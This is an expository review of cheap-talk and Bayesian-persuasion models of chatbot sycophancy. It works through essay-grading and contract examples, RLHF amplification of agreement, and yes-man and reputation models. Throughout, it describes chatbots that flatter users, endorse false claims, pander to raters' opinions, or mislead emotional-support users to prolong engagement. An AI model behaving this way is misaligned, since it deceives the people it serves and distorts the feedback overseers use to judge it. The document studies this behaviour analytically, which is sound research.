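# Cheap-talk and Bayesian-persuasion models of user and chatbot interaction

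## How a chatbot's answer becomes a game between sender and receiver

Cheap-talk and Bayesian-persuasion models are two families of economic models about advice from an interested party. In both, one party knows something that another must act on, and prefers that the other act a certain way. Economists built these models with salespeople, lobbyists and job applicants in mind. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to chatbots, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A user who asks a chatbot to judge her work is in roughly the position of an employer who asks job applicants how able they are.

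Two examples recur throughout. In the first, a user asks the chatbot how good her essay is. The essay's quality is a number $\omega$ between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (superb). In the second, the user makes a claim, such as that her contract lets her cancel without a fee, and asks whether she is right. In this case, she is either right or wrong.

### The parts of the game

The chatbot is the sender, the user is the receiver, and the chatbot's answer is the message. The state is the fact the user wants to know, such as the essay's quality $\omega$ or whether the claim is right. The action is what the user does after reading the answer. In the contract example, the action is whether she cancels. In the essay example, it is simplest to treat the action as a number $a$, her working estimate of the quality, because she uses that estimate to decide whether to submit the essay or keep revising.

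A payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome suits one of the parties. The user does best when her estimate is correct. Her payoff is usually written as $-(a-\omega)^2$, so she loses the square of her error. Her best estimate after any message is then the average quality of the essays that would have drawn that message. The chatbot's payoff is highest when her estimate is $\omega + b$, where $b$ is the approval bias. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant of ability $t$ who would most like the employer to believe her ability is $t + b$. She wants to look a bit better than she is because the pay is better, but she doesn't want to end up in a job she can't do.

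These models usually assume that the sender knows the state exactly. This is a simplification in the essay example. In the claim example, it is easy to relax by assuming instead that the chatbot forms a judgment that is correct with probability $q$, its accuracy.

### What one answer does to a belief

The user starts with a prior, her probability for the state before she reads the answer, and ends with a posterior, her probability afterwards. Bayes' rule takes her from one to the other. It is easiest to use in odds, where a probability of 60% becomes odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5:

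$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim right})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim wrong})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the user gives her claim a 60% chance of being right, and the chatbot is impartial with accuracy $q = 0.8$. It confirms a right claim 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 4. That raises her odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 86%. A "no" has a ratio of 1/4 and lowers her probability to about 27%.

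Now suppose the chatbot confirms whatever anyone suggests to it. Both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60%. The "yes" on her screen may be worded exactly as before, but the chatbot would now have said "yes" even if she had been wrong. She never sees the answer she would have got in that case, which is why the theory focuses on the rule that produced a reply much more than on its wording.

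### Equilibrium, and why babbling is always one

There is a circularity here. How the user should read "excellent" depends on which essays the chatbot calls excellent. But which essays it pays the chatbot to call excellent depends on how the user reads the word. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a way of answering and a way of reading that fit each other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, lists three conditions for the version that applies here, perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

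- in every state, the sender picks a message that serves it best, given how the receiver will react;
- after every message, the receiver takes the action that is best given her beliefs;
- for every message the sender actually uses, those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule.

A message is cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, nobody can verify it and it binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin think such messages can still be informative, because the receiver's reaction affects the sender, and a sender who shares the receiver's interests loses if the receiver acts on a falsehood. In their simplest case, an applicant will enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, and the undemanding one only if she isn't. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If she instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her word carries no information.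 A chatbot that always gains when the user believes its claim, true or false, is in the position of this second applicant.

Even where honest talk could work, there is also an equilibrium in which the chatbot's words convey nothing. If the user ignores everything the chatbot says about her essay, the chatbot gains nothing by fitting its words to the essay's quality, so it might as well praise every essay or choose its adjectives at random. And if the words have no connection with the quality, the user is right to ignore them and rely on her prior. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so all three conditions hold. Economists call this babbling. Since the argument doesn't depend on the size of the bias, it applies to every cheap-talk game, including one with no bias.

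Farrell and Rabin call the babbling outcome absurd when the two sides share both a language and an interest in being understood. People start from the usual meaning of a word and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that meets certain technical conditions, and some equilibria are poor predictions of behavior. So cheap-talk figures for how much information gets through are normally for the most informative equilibrium. They are upper limits, and the parties may communicate less.

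### Two theories that differ over commitment

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the cases between the extremes, where the sender's interests partly overlap with the receiver's. The sender ends up deliberately vague, dividing the range of possible states into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the true state. Under some further assumptions, the best available equilibrium is better for the receiver when the two parties' preferences are closer. In the essay example, the sender would give one of a few broad grades instead of an exact mark, and the number of grades would depend on $b$. The result still stands, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct version.

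Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a sender can gain by choosing what to tell a perfectly rational receiver who knows the sender is trying to steer her. They found that it often can. In their leading example, a prosecutor designs an investigation that raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what he is doing. In this theory, the sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal before it learns the state, and the receiver knows the rule. Babbling is no longer a concern because the rule determines what each message means. The wider study of choosing what others get to know in order to influence what they do is called information design, and Bergemann and Morris treat Bayesian persuasion as one part of it.

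The two theories differ on whether the sender is committed, meaning that it cannot depart from its rule once it has seen the state. Suppose a chatbot's maker announces that it will write "excellent" only for the best tenth of essays, and then a user who wants that praise submits a middling one. In the cheap-talk model, the chatbot can still write "excellent". The user can work this out, so the word is less informative to her from the start. With commitment, the word keeps its announced meaning. Wolitzky points out that persuasion can bring about more outcomes than cheap talk because the sender doesn't need a reason to follow its rule in each case.

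Language model researchers have drawn on both cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, choose cheap talk, arguing that a language model answers after it has seen the relevant input and can't commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, compare their results to Bayesian persuasion because the user in their model can fully know the chatbot's strategy and still be misled.

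### Why a chatbot may lean toward approval

All of this assumes a chatbot with a bias toward approval. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, but researchers disagree on what the term covers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. Other researchers also count flattery and emotional validation that involve no factual error. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word implies a wish to please, while most tests only check whether a model's answer moves toward the user's. They would prefer a plainer label for those tests, such as "agreeableness bias".

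For the claim example, it is enough to define the sycophancy rate $s$ narrowly, as the probability that the chatbot agrees with the user regardless of its own judgment. This differs from the share of false claims the chatbot endorses, because a chatbot with $s = 0$ and an accuracy of 0.8 would still endorse a fifth of false claims by mistake.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the human flatterer, who is after something, with a chatbot whose agreement emerges from its training data, optimisation objectives and designers' choices. What the chatbot "wants", its payoff in the model, is shorthand for whatever those processes rewarded.

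In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks and can then score any answer. Training shifts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model will learn that preference too.

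*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises two findings from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Several commercial assistants showed sycophancy, and existing human preference data showed that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

That correlation in the data doesn't explain how a mild preference among raters could become a strong habit in the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues offer a mechanism in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. As a simplified example, suppose the original model endorses a false claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and raters comparing the two answers pick the endorsement 60% of the time. Under the standard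 statistical model of such comparisons, the gap in score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $1.5^{\beta}$. With the raters' preference unchanged, the chatbot endorses the claim 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 76% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

By the same arithmetic, a model that never endorsed the claim to begin with has odds of zero, which multiplication cannot raise, so a model that is firm in its own knowledge is largely unaffected. If raters reliably prefer corrections, training makes the model less likely to endorse the claim. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common, though far from universal across prompts, and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

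RLHF is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 openly available models from five families at successive stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models (those trained only to predict text) and present in every model with further training. That fits the RLHF account, but the further training also includes a stage in which the model imitates example answers, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't by itself show that the ratings caused the behaviour. The study also distinguishes this behaviour from a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, and notes that earlier measurements had found sycophancy in models before any such training.

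Commercial measures can push in the same direction. Chandra and colleagues cite evidence that users often give positive feedback to agreeable responses and engage more with agreeable bots. A company that chose between two versions of its chatbot by thumbs-up clicks or return visits would tend to keep the more agreeable one, even if nobody there had asked for flattery. Something like this appears to have happened at least once. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, blamed a lapse in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

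### The two questions

The size of this bias, $b$, affects how much information the chatbot can convey. If $b$ is zero, the chatbot can tell the user exactly how good her essay is, and she can believe it. If $b$ is large enough, its praise carries no information. In between, we can use the theory to work out how many grades of praise she can tell apart, which depends on whether the chatbot can commit in advance to a rule for giving praise.

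The other question is when the chatbot's agreement should change her belief. The user who went from 60% to 86% on hearing "yes" calculated correctly but assumed the chatbot was impartial, so she is called a naive user in this literature. An informed user allows for the chance that the chatbot would have said "yes" anyway, and ends up somewhere between 60% and 86%, depending on $s$.

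## Specifying what the chatbot wants and whether it can commit

Before we can calculate how much a user can learn from a chatbot's praise, we have to decide what the chatbot gains by giving it. We also have to decide whether approval depends on the chatbot's words or on what the user believes after reading them, and whether its way of answering counts as a rule fixed in advance. These choices can determine whether the model treats the same chatbot as informative or useless. Most of them affect what behaviour the model predicts, so a modeller can often detect a bad choice by comparing those predictions with actual behaviour.

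### What earns approval

The simplest payoff is $-(a-\omega-b)^2$, where the constant approval bias $b$ is the only parameter to estimate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use it for advisers such as sales assistants and recommender systems. It suits a chatbot that gains when the user is pleased but loses when she is badly misled, for example because she submits a hopeless essay and blames the chatbot for the rejection.

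A chatbot with a constant upward bias rates work too highly whatever the user thinks of it. This is easy to test. Suppose a user says she is ashamed of an essay that is actually decent. If the chatbot underrates the essay to agree with her, a constant upward bias is the wrong way to model its payoff.

A model can also assume that the chatbot wants the same reaction from the user whatever the truth is. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models emotional-support chatbots this way. The chatbot gets a payoff of 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 if she stops, whether or not she needs support. Economists call such payoffs state-independent. They fit a product whose maker counts only minutes of use or renewed subscriptions. If a chatbot corrects dangerous mistakes more readily than trivial ones, the assumption fits badly, because a chatbot whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth would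 have no reason to treat the two differently.

A third option is a weighted sum of the user's accuracy and her feeling of being confirmed. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, credit Rayo and Segal (2010) with studying disclosure rules that maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare. For the essay, let $\lambda$ be the weight on feeling confirmed, and suppose the user feels confirmed to the extent that she thinks well of her work. The chatbot's payoff is then

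$$-(1-\lambda)(a-\omega)^2 + \lambda a$$

which is highest at $a = \omega + \frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}$. So this is the constant-bias payoff again, with $b = \frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}$. A weight of one-sixth gives a bias of 0.1 and a weight of one-half gives a bias of 0.5. As $\lambda$ approaches 1 the bias grows without limit, and we are left with a chatbot that wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth. It's useful to know that these payoffs lie on one scale, because a modeller who is unsure between them is really unsure about the size of $\lambda$.

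The result changes if "feeling confirmed" means hearing her own opinion back. Let $h$ be the quality she says the essay has, and replace $\lambda a$ with $-\lambda(a-h)^2$. The chatbot's ideal estimate becomes $(1-\lambda)\omega + \lambda h$, a compromise between the truth and her opinion. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and $h = 0.8$, the ideal estimate is 0.5 for an essay of quality 0.4 and 0.875 for an essay of quality 0.9. The bias is upward for essays she overrates and downward for essays she underrates. If her opinions are right on average, these biases cancel out over many essays, so a study that measured only the average error would find no bias.

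Some researchers specify the chatbot's conforming behaviour directly, without deriving it from a payoff. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a sycophantic chatbot that draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased chatbot would draw them from the world as it is. If the user asked about the cancellation fee, the sycophantic chatbot would give cases like hers in which people cancelled for free. This can mislead even an unbiased user if she believes the examples are a fair sample. Chandra and colleagues also model how the user states her opinion. Each time she speaks, she picks a view at random in proportion to her current confidence, so a user who is 60% sure would say "I think I can cancel" 60% of the time and voice doubts otherwise. The opinion the chatbot conforms to can therefore change during a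 conversation.

Behavioural rules like these are easier to measure than payoffs, and they don't require anyone to say what a chatbot wants. But without a payoff, we can't predict how the chatbot's behaviour would change if users became more sceptical or the company changed what it rewards.

### Approval for the words or for their effect

In all the payoffs above, the chatbot's words matter only through the user's estimate $a$ or what she does, so the talk is cheap.

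Approval may depend on the words themselves. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) defines the chatbot's payoff as the feedback it receives, which may favor agreement and confident writing over correctness, and the payoff does not depend on what the user ends up believing. This fits a rater who compares two answers and prefers the friendlier one without acting on either. Whether a user returns a month later, however, may depend on what happened when they followed the advice. The payoff of a chatbot shaped by both ratings and return visits probably depends partly on its words and partly on their consequences.

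If disagreement in itself annoys the user, it becomes a costly signal, meaning a message that is informative because the sender would accept the loss from sending it only in some states. Suppose the chatbot knows what fee, if any, the user must pay to cancel her contract. It loses one unit of approval by writing "you're wrong." If she cancels in the false belief that it is free, the chatbot later loses three units when the fee is \$2,000, but only a fifth of a unit when the fee is \$20. It will therefore correct her about the \$2,000 fee but not the \$20 one. She learns from a correction both that she is wrong and that the mistake is expensive. She learns much less from agreement, because the chatbot would also agree if she were wrong about a small fee. A chatbot with no stake in the consequences would always agree, to avoid losing approval.

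A model can also assume that the sender is averse to lying rather than to disagreement. Hafalir and Menzies (2022) analyse a contract between an employer and an agent with this aversion. If it is strong enough, the employer can offer the contract she would choose if nothing were hidden from her. If only the agent knows how strong it is, some lying remains. Training that penalised false statements would push a chatbot towards such an aversion, but only on questions where the trainer can identify a falsehood.

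Praise that nobody believes can help show whether a chatbot earns approval through users' beliefs or through the words themselves. Once users read "excellent" as "average", a chatbot that cares only about their beliefs gains nothing from the word, but one that earns approval for the word itself will keep using it. If a chatbot keeps flattering users who openly discount its praise, a pure cheap-talk model probably omits part of what the chatbot gains from flattery.

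### Conformity without any wish to deceive

In the models so far, the chatbot conforms because somebody enjoys agreement. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that conformity can arise even when the evaluator wants only the truth. He models a firm that judges its workers subjectively and must motivate their effort.

The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, gives a plain version of the model. A boss needs to estimate a number $X$. An employee can work to obtain a noisy signal $S$ of $X$, and the harder he works, the less noisy the signal is. The boss has her own, even noisier estimate $B$. If nobody will ever learn more about $X$, she can only reward the employee for reporting something close to $B$. This encourages him to study $X$, since $B$ is related to $X$, but it also encourages him to study $B$.

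Human raters are often in the boss's position. Suppose a rater is judging an answer about the cancellation clause, and her own opinion on such questions is correct 70% of the time. The chatbot's judgment is correct 80% of the time, and beforehand the claim is as likely to be right as wrong. The chatbot judges it wrong. If it has no idea what the rater thinks, the chance that she also thinks it wrong is

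$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

Honest answers therefore match the rater's opinion 62% of the time and lies match it 38% of the time, so honesty scores higher. Now suppose the prompt contains a hint that she thinks the claim is right. If such hints reflect her opinion more than 62% of the time, the hint predicts her opinion better than the chatbot's own judgment does, and agreeing scores higher. If the prompt states her opinion outright, agreeing matches it every time, and the chatbot's knowledge of contracts doesn't affect its score. The rater creates this incentive to flatter without asking for flattery, because she rewards answers that look correct to her.

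The same post objects that the model doesn't match how real bosses behave. A boss in this position should hide her opinion until she has the report, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. The objection seems weaker for chatbots, because a user who types her opinion into a prompt didn't design the reward scheme and may not know that mentioning her opinion affects the answer.

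Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts so that its workers stay honest. The counterpart in training would be to give less weight to ratings on questions that raters can't check. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute Prendergast's conclusion in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that suitably designed contracts can secure both effort and truthful reports. Conformity in Prendergast's model therefore results from rewarding agreement with the evaluator in the obvious way, and is not inevitable.

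A related mechanism works through reputation. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), a reader who is unsure how good a news source is reasonably thinks better of it when its reports match her prior beliefs. News firms therefore slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, which is always correct, or a poor one, which answers at random. The user is 80% sure of her claim and expects honest answers, so she expects a good chatbot to agree with her 80% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. Hearing "you're right" raises her probability that the chatbot is good from 50% to 62%, and hearing "you're wrong" lowers it to 29%, so a chatbot that wants to seem competent should agree.

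Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers receive independent evidence about the truth. In the example, suppose the user later finds out whether she could cancel. The chatbot, which doesn't know whether it is the good kind, now does best by giving the answer most likely to prove correct. Its judgment is correct 75% of the time on average. If the user is 60% sure she is right and the chatbot judges that she is wrong, the probability that she is right falls to 33%, so the chatbot should tell her she is wrong. If she started at 80%, the probability falls only to 57%, so the chatbot should still say "you're right", and she never learns that its evidence pointed the other way.

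*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies this second situation in general. The expert cares only about seeming well informed, and the evaluator sees the true state before judging her. Checking answers against the truth reduces conformity but does not remove it, and the expert is typically still not fully honest. When the prior strongly favors one side, she shades her report toward that side. When the prior is more balanced, she is tempted to understate how strong her evidence is. In equilibrium she can send at most two distinct messages, so she can convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength, and if the prior is lopsided enough she can convey nothing.

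*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) applies reputational cheap talk to chatbot training and finds that a system's best strategy depends on the form of the reward. If the reward rises with the rater's confidence that a system is informed, an uninformed system does best by giving answers the rater already finds plausible. If the rater instead picks one of two answers, and favors the less expected one when both seem equally credible, the informed system can do best by telling the truth.

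A wish to impress doesn't always produce agreement. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person who alone knows how accurate his information is may defy an instruction to show that he is able. An adviser may also pander while sharing nearly all of the user's interests. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent who recommends one of several projects but doesn't value the principal's option of choosing none. The agent leans toward projects that look better at first glance, even when both parties would gain from another. Similarly, a chatbot that gains only when the user accepts one of its suggested essay topics might recommend the topic she is most likely to accept.

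### Who the sender is and whether it commits

Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk because they think a language model can't commit. Pahuja and colleagues instead assume commitment. Their developer decides during training how often the chatbot will send each message in each state, and the trained chatbot follows that rule. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also gives its sender a committed rule. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) varies the sender's behaviour through its prompt, for instance by adjusting how much detail a recommendation letter gives about a student.

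The disagreement is partly about who the sender is. The cheap-talk description is natural if the sender is the chatbot at the moment of answering, because it has already seen the essay. If the sender is the company, it chose the training data and instructions before the essay existed, and its rule is literally fixed because a trained model doesn't change between one user and the next.

A fixed rule isn't enough, though. Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, say that commitment helps because the receiver can check beforehand that following the sender's signals makes sense. A chatbot's user usually can't check this, because she hasn't seen the rule and the company may change it next month. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's picture of the chatbot can differ from how it behaves.

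Assuming that users know the chatbot's rule when they don't can badly understate the harm. Pahuja and colleagues find that their chatbot's occasional deception doesn't lower the user's expected payoff, but the user in their model knows how often it deceives. Suppose that 30% of users need support, that talking benefits only them, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without advice, a user does best not to talk and is right 70% of the time. If the chatbot tells everyone that they need support and she believes it, she always talks and is right 30% of the time.

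Whether the chatbot acts like a committed sender also depends on how the company arrived at the rule. RLHF scores each answer separately, for a prompt that has already arrived, so it pushes the chatbot toward whichever answer scores best in each case. This is close to how a sender without commitment behaves. A committed sender sometimes has to forgo approval in a particular case to keep its words believable. In Pahuja and colleagues' model, the rule that is best for the chatbot has it tell some users who are fine that they are fine, although it could have kept them talking. Scoring each conversation by engagement would tend to train this restraint away. A company that instead compares whole versions of its chatbot by long-run retention is choosing between rules, so the persuasion model describes it better, provided that users learn roughly what the rule is.

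*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) argues that the assumption of commitment in advance fits open conversation poorly. It instead has the persuader explain, during the conversation, how its messages depend on the facts. This tells the user what the rule is supposed to be, but if she can't check the explanation, it is still cheap talk. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) relies on evidence that can be checked. The sender can disclose which experiment it ran and what the result was, and if it discloses anything else, the receiver forms a belief that leaves the sender no better off. Under suitable conditions, this produces the same outcomes as if the sender had committed in advance. A chatbot that quotes the cancellation clause for the user to look up is nearer to this case than one that only assures her she is right.

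### A fixed rule that the user cannot see

Between a known rule and no rule lies the case where users know how often the chatbot gives each verdict but not which essays get which. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't profit by tampering with its messages while keeping their overall frequencies the same. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) sets out the timing:

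1. The sender chooses a rule, which the receiver can't observe.
2. The sender learns the state and sends a message drawn according to the rule.
3. The receiver sees the message and the overall frequencies of all messages, and then acts.

Suppose users know from published figures that the chatbot calls a tenth of essays "excellent". The company could secretly move the label from strong essays to weak ones without changing that fraction. Whether the company gains from doing so depends on its payoff.

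Suppose the chatbot has a constant upward bias $b$ and grades a strong essay of quality $\omega_H$ and a weak one of quality $\omega_L$. The better label leads the user to estimate quality $a_H$, and the worse label leads to $a_L$. Swapping the labels increases the chatbot's total loss by $2(a_H-a_L)(\omega_H-\omega_L)$, which is 0.7 for essays of 0.9 and 0.2 and estimates of 0.8 and 0.3. This increase doesn't depend on $b$, so even a strongly biased chatbot has no reason to swap the labels. A user who knows how often each label should appear prevents the chatbot from inflating every grade, and giving the good grades to the wrong essays would increase the chatbot's own loss.

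If the company's payoff is state-independent, the swap doesn't change it, because the company gains equally from each user who reacts as it wishes. Lin and Liu show that every disclosure policy is then credible. This partly justifies the assumption of Pahuja and colleagues, because their users would need to see only how often the chatbot tells people that they need support, not the developer's rule.

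But suppose that discouraged writers tend to cancel their subscriptions, so that "excellent" is worth three units of revenue when the essay is weak and one when it is strong. Moving the label from a strong essay to a weak one now gains two units, and users who see only how often each label is used can't detect the change. Lin and Liu find an extreme version of this in the market for used goods of uncertain quality. A seller who could commit would maximise her profit by revealing quality perfectly, but without commitment she can't credibly disclose anything useful.

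This requires someone to publish the frequencies, and the frequencies must stay accurate when the company updates the chatbot. A user who sees only her own conversations knows neither the rule nor the frequencies. If the chatbot's answers respond to incentives, cheap talk is the safer model for her. Otherwise, it is safer for her to assume a fixed sycophancy rate $s$, which she has to estimate.

| What the chatbot gains from | What the user knows of its rule | Matching game |
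|---|---|---|
| An estimate $b$ above the truth, or a weighted sum of accuracy and a high estimate | Only what she can work out from its incentives | Cheap talk with partly shared interests (Hasani Balyani and colleagues) |
| One reaction, whatever the truth | Only what she can work out from its incentives | Cheap talk with state-independent payoffs (Arieli and colleagues) |
| One reaction, whatever the truth | The whole rule, fixed in advance | Bayesian persuasion (Pahuja and colleagues) |
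| Any of these payoffs | Only the frequency of each message | Credible persuasion (Lin and Liu) |
| An estimate between the truth and her stated opinion | Only what she can work out from its incentives | Cheap talk with a bias that changes direction |
| Pleasing words, with some stake in the outcome | Only what she can work out from its incentives | Costly signalling |
| Matching a rater's own noisy opinion | The reward scheme | Yes-man model (Prendergast) |
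| Seeming well informed | Only what she can work out from its incentives | Reputational cheap talk (Ottaviani and Sørensen; Gentzkow and Shapiro) |
| No payoff specified; it conforms at a fixed rate $s$ | Possibly nothing | Inference about an unknown rule (Chandra and colleagues) |

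## How much information survives when the chatbot cannot commit

In the first example, the essay, the chatbot has a constant approval bias $b$ and can't commit to a way of marking. Before reading its answer, the user considers every essay quality between 0 and 1 equally likely, so her best estimate is 0.5.

The chatbot's marks can't reveal an essay's exact quality in equilibrium. Suppose $b = 0.1$, meaning the chatbot wants the user's estimate to be 0.1 above the true quality, and the user believes any mark she reads. If the essay's quality is 0.4, the chatbot reports 0.5. If she starts subtracting 0.1 from every mark, it reports 0.6, and if she subtracts 0.2, it reports 0.7. Whatever she subtracts, the chatbot gains by adding 0.1 more than that.

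Broad grades can remain credible even when the chatbot cannot commit. With only two grades, giving a weak essay the higher one raises the user's estimate by a large step, and the chatbot is worse off if her estimate ends up too far above the truth. The grades must be broad enough for this loss to deter the chatbot from inflating them.

### How many grades the bias allows

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages in this kind of game always indicate only which range the true value falls in. The version with a uniform prior and squared losses can be solved by hand, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues use it as a benchmark for language models.

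Suppose $N$ grades divide the scale at the points $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. A user who hears grade $j$ learns that the quality lies between $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$, and her best estimate $a_j$ is the midpoint of that interval.

Now consider an essay exactly on the boundary $t_j$. The chatbot must be indifferent between the grades on either side. If it preferred the higher one, it would also give that grade to essays just below the boundary, so the boundary would not be where we assumed. Its ideal estimate for this essay is $t_j + b$, and it dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally, so the ideal must lie halfway between the two estimates on offer:

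$$t_j + b = \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}$$

Let $\ell_j$ be the length of interval $j$. The lower estimate is $\ell_j/2$ below the boundary and the upper one is $\ell_{j+1}/2$ above it, so the point halfway between them is $t_j + (\ell_{j+1} - \ell_j)/4$. Setting this equal to $t_j + b$ gives

$$\ell_{j+1} = \ell_j + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. Since the lengths add up to 1,

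$$N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

The lowest interval must have a positive length, which requires $N(N-1) < 1/(2b)$. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

$$N^* = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At $b = 1/4$ the expression inside them is exactly 1, so from there on only one interval fits and only babbling remains. In the weighted payoff from the previous section, a bias of 1/4 corresponds to a weight of one-third on the user feeling confirmed. A chatbot can thus put twice as much weight on her accuracy as on her feelings and still be unable to tell her anything about the essay's quality.

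The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues report the figures for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the other two rows follow from the same formulas.

| Bias $b$ | Grades | Boundaries between grades | User's estimates | Expected squared error | Reduction from babbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.011, 0.054, 0.137, 0.260, 0.423, 0.626, 0.869 | 0.003 | 96% |
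| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.150, 0.650 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.130, 0.630 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0% |

The number of grades is only a rough guide to how much the user learns. At $b = 0.08$ there are three, but the lowest covers barely 1% of essays, and merging the three into the best two-grade equilibrium would raise her expected squared error only from 0.026 to 0.027. The error itself has a simple formula:

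$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

The first term is the error she would make with $N$ grades of equal length, and the second is the extra error from their unequal lengths.

At $b = 0.1$ the chatbot has two usable grades, which we can call "needs work" and "strong". "Needs work" covers qualities from 0 to 0.3 and leads the user to estimate 0.15. "Strong" covers everything from 0.3 to 1 and leads her to estimate 0.65. For an essay of exactly 0.3 the chatbot would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each, so it has no reason to prefer either grade. The expected squared error is

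$$0.3 \times \frac{0.3^2}{12} + 0.7 \times \frac{0.7^2}{12} \approx 0.031$$

compared with $1/12$, or about 0.083, if she learned nothing.

The chatbot is also worse off under this arrangement. Her estimates are right on average within each grade, so it never gets the average overestimate of 0.1 that it prefers. Its expected loss is her expected squared error plus $b^2$, or about 0.041. If it could report exact marks and have her believe them, its loss would be 0.01. It would therefore agree to be honest before seeing any essays, but it couldn't keep that promise after seeing one.

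### Why high praise is vaguer than low praise

In the example, "strong" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "needs work" because the chatbot's bias is upward. The chatbot has a reason to move essays up a grade but never down, and only the risk of pushing the user's estimate too high stops it from moving them up. The higher grade therefore has to be broad enough that, for a borderline essay, its average is above what even a chatbot with an upward bias wants the user to believe.

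Criticism can be more precise than praise because chatbots have less incentive to fake it. The standard deviation of essay quality is about 0.09 among essays graded "needs work" and about 0.20 among those graded "strong". Much of the lost information is about good writers' essays. An essay of 0.95 earns the same grade as an essay of 0.31, and the chatbot cannot credibly tell the better writer how well she has done.

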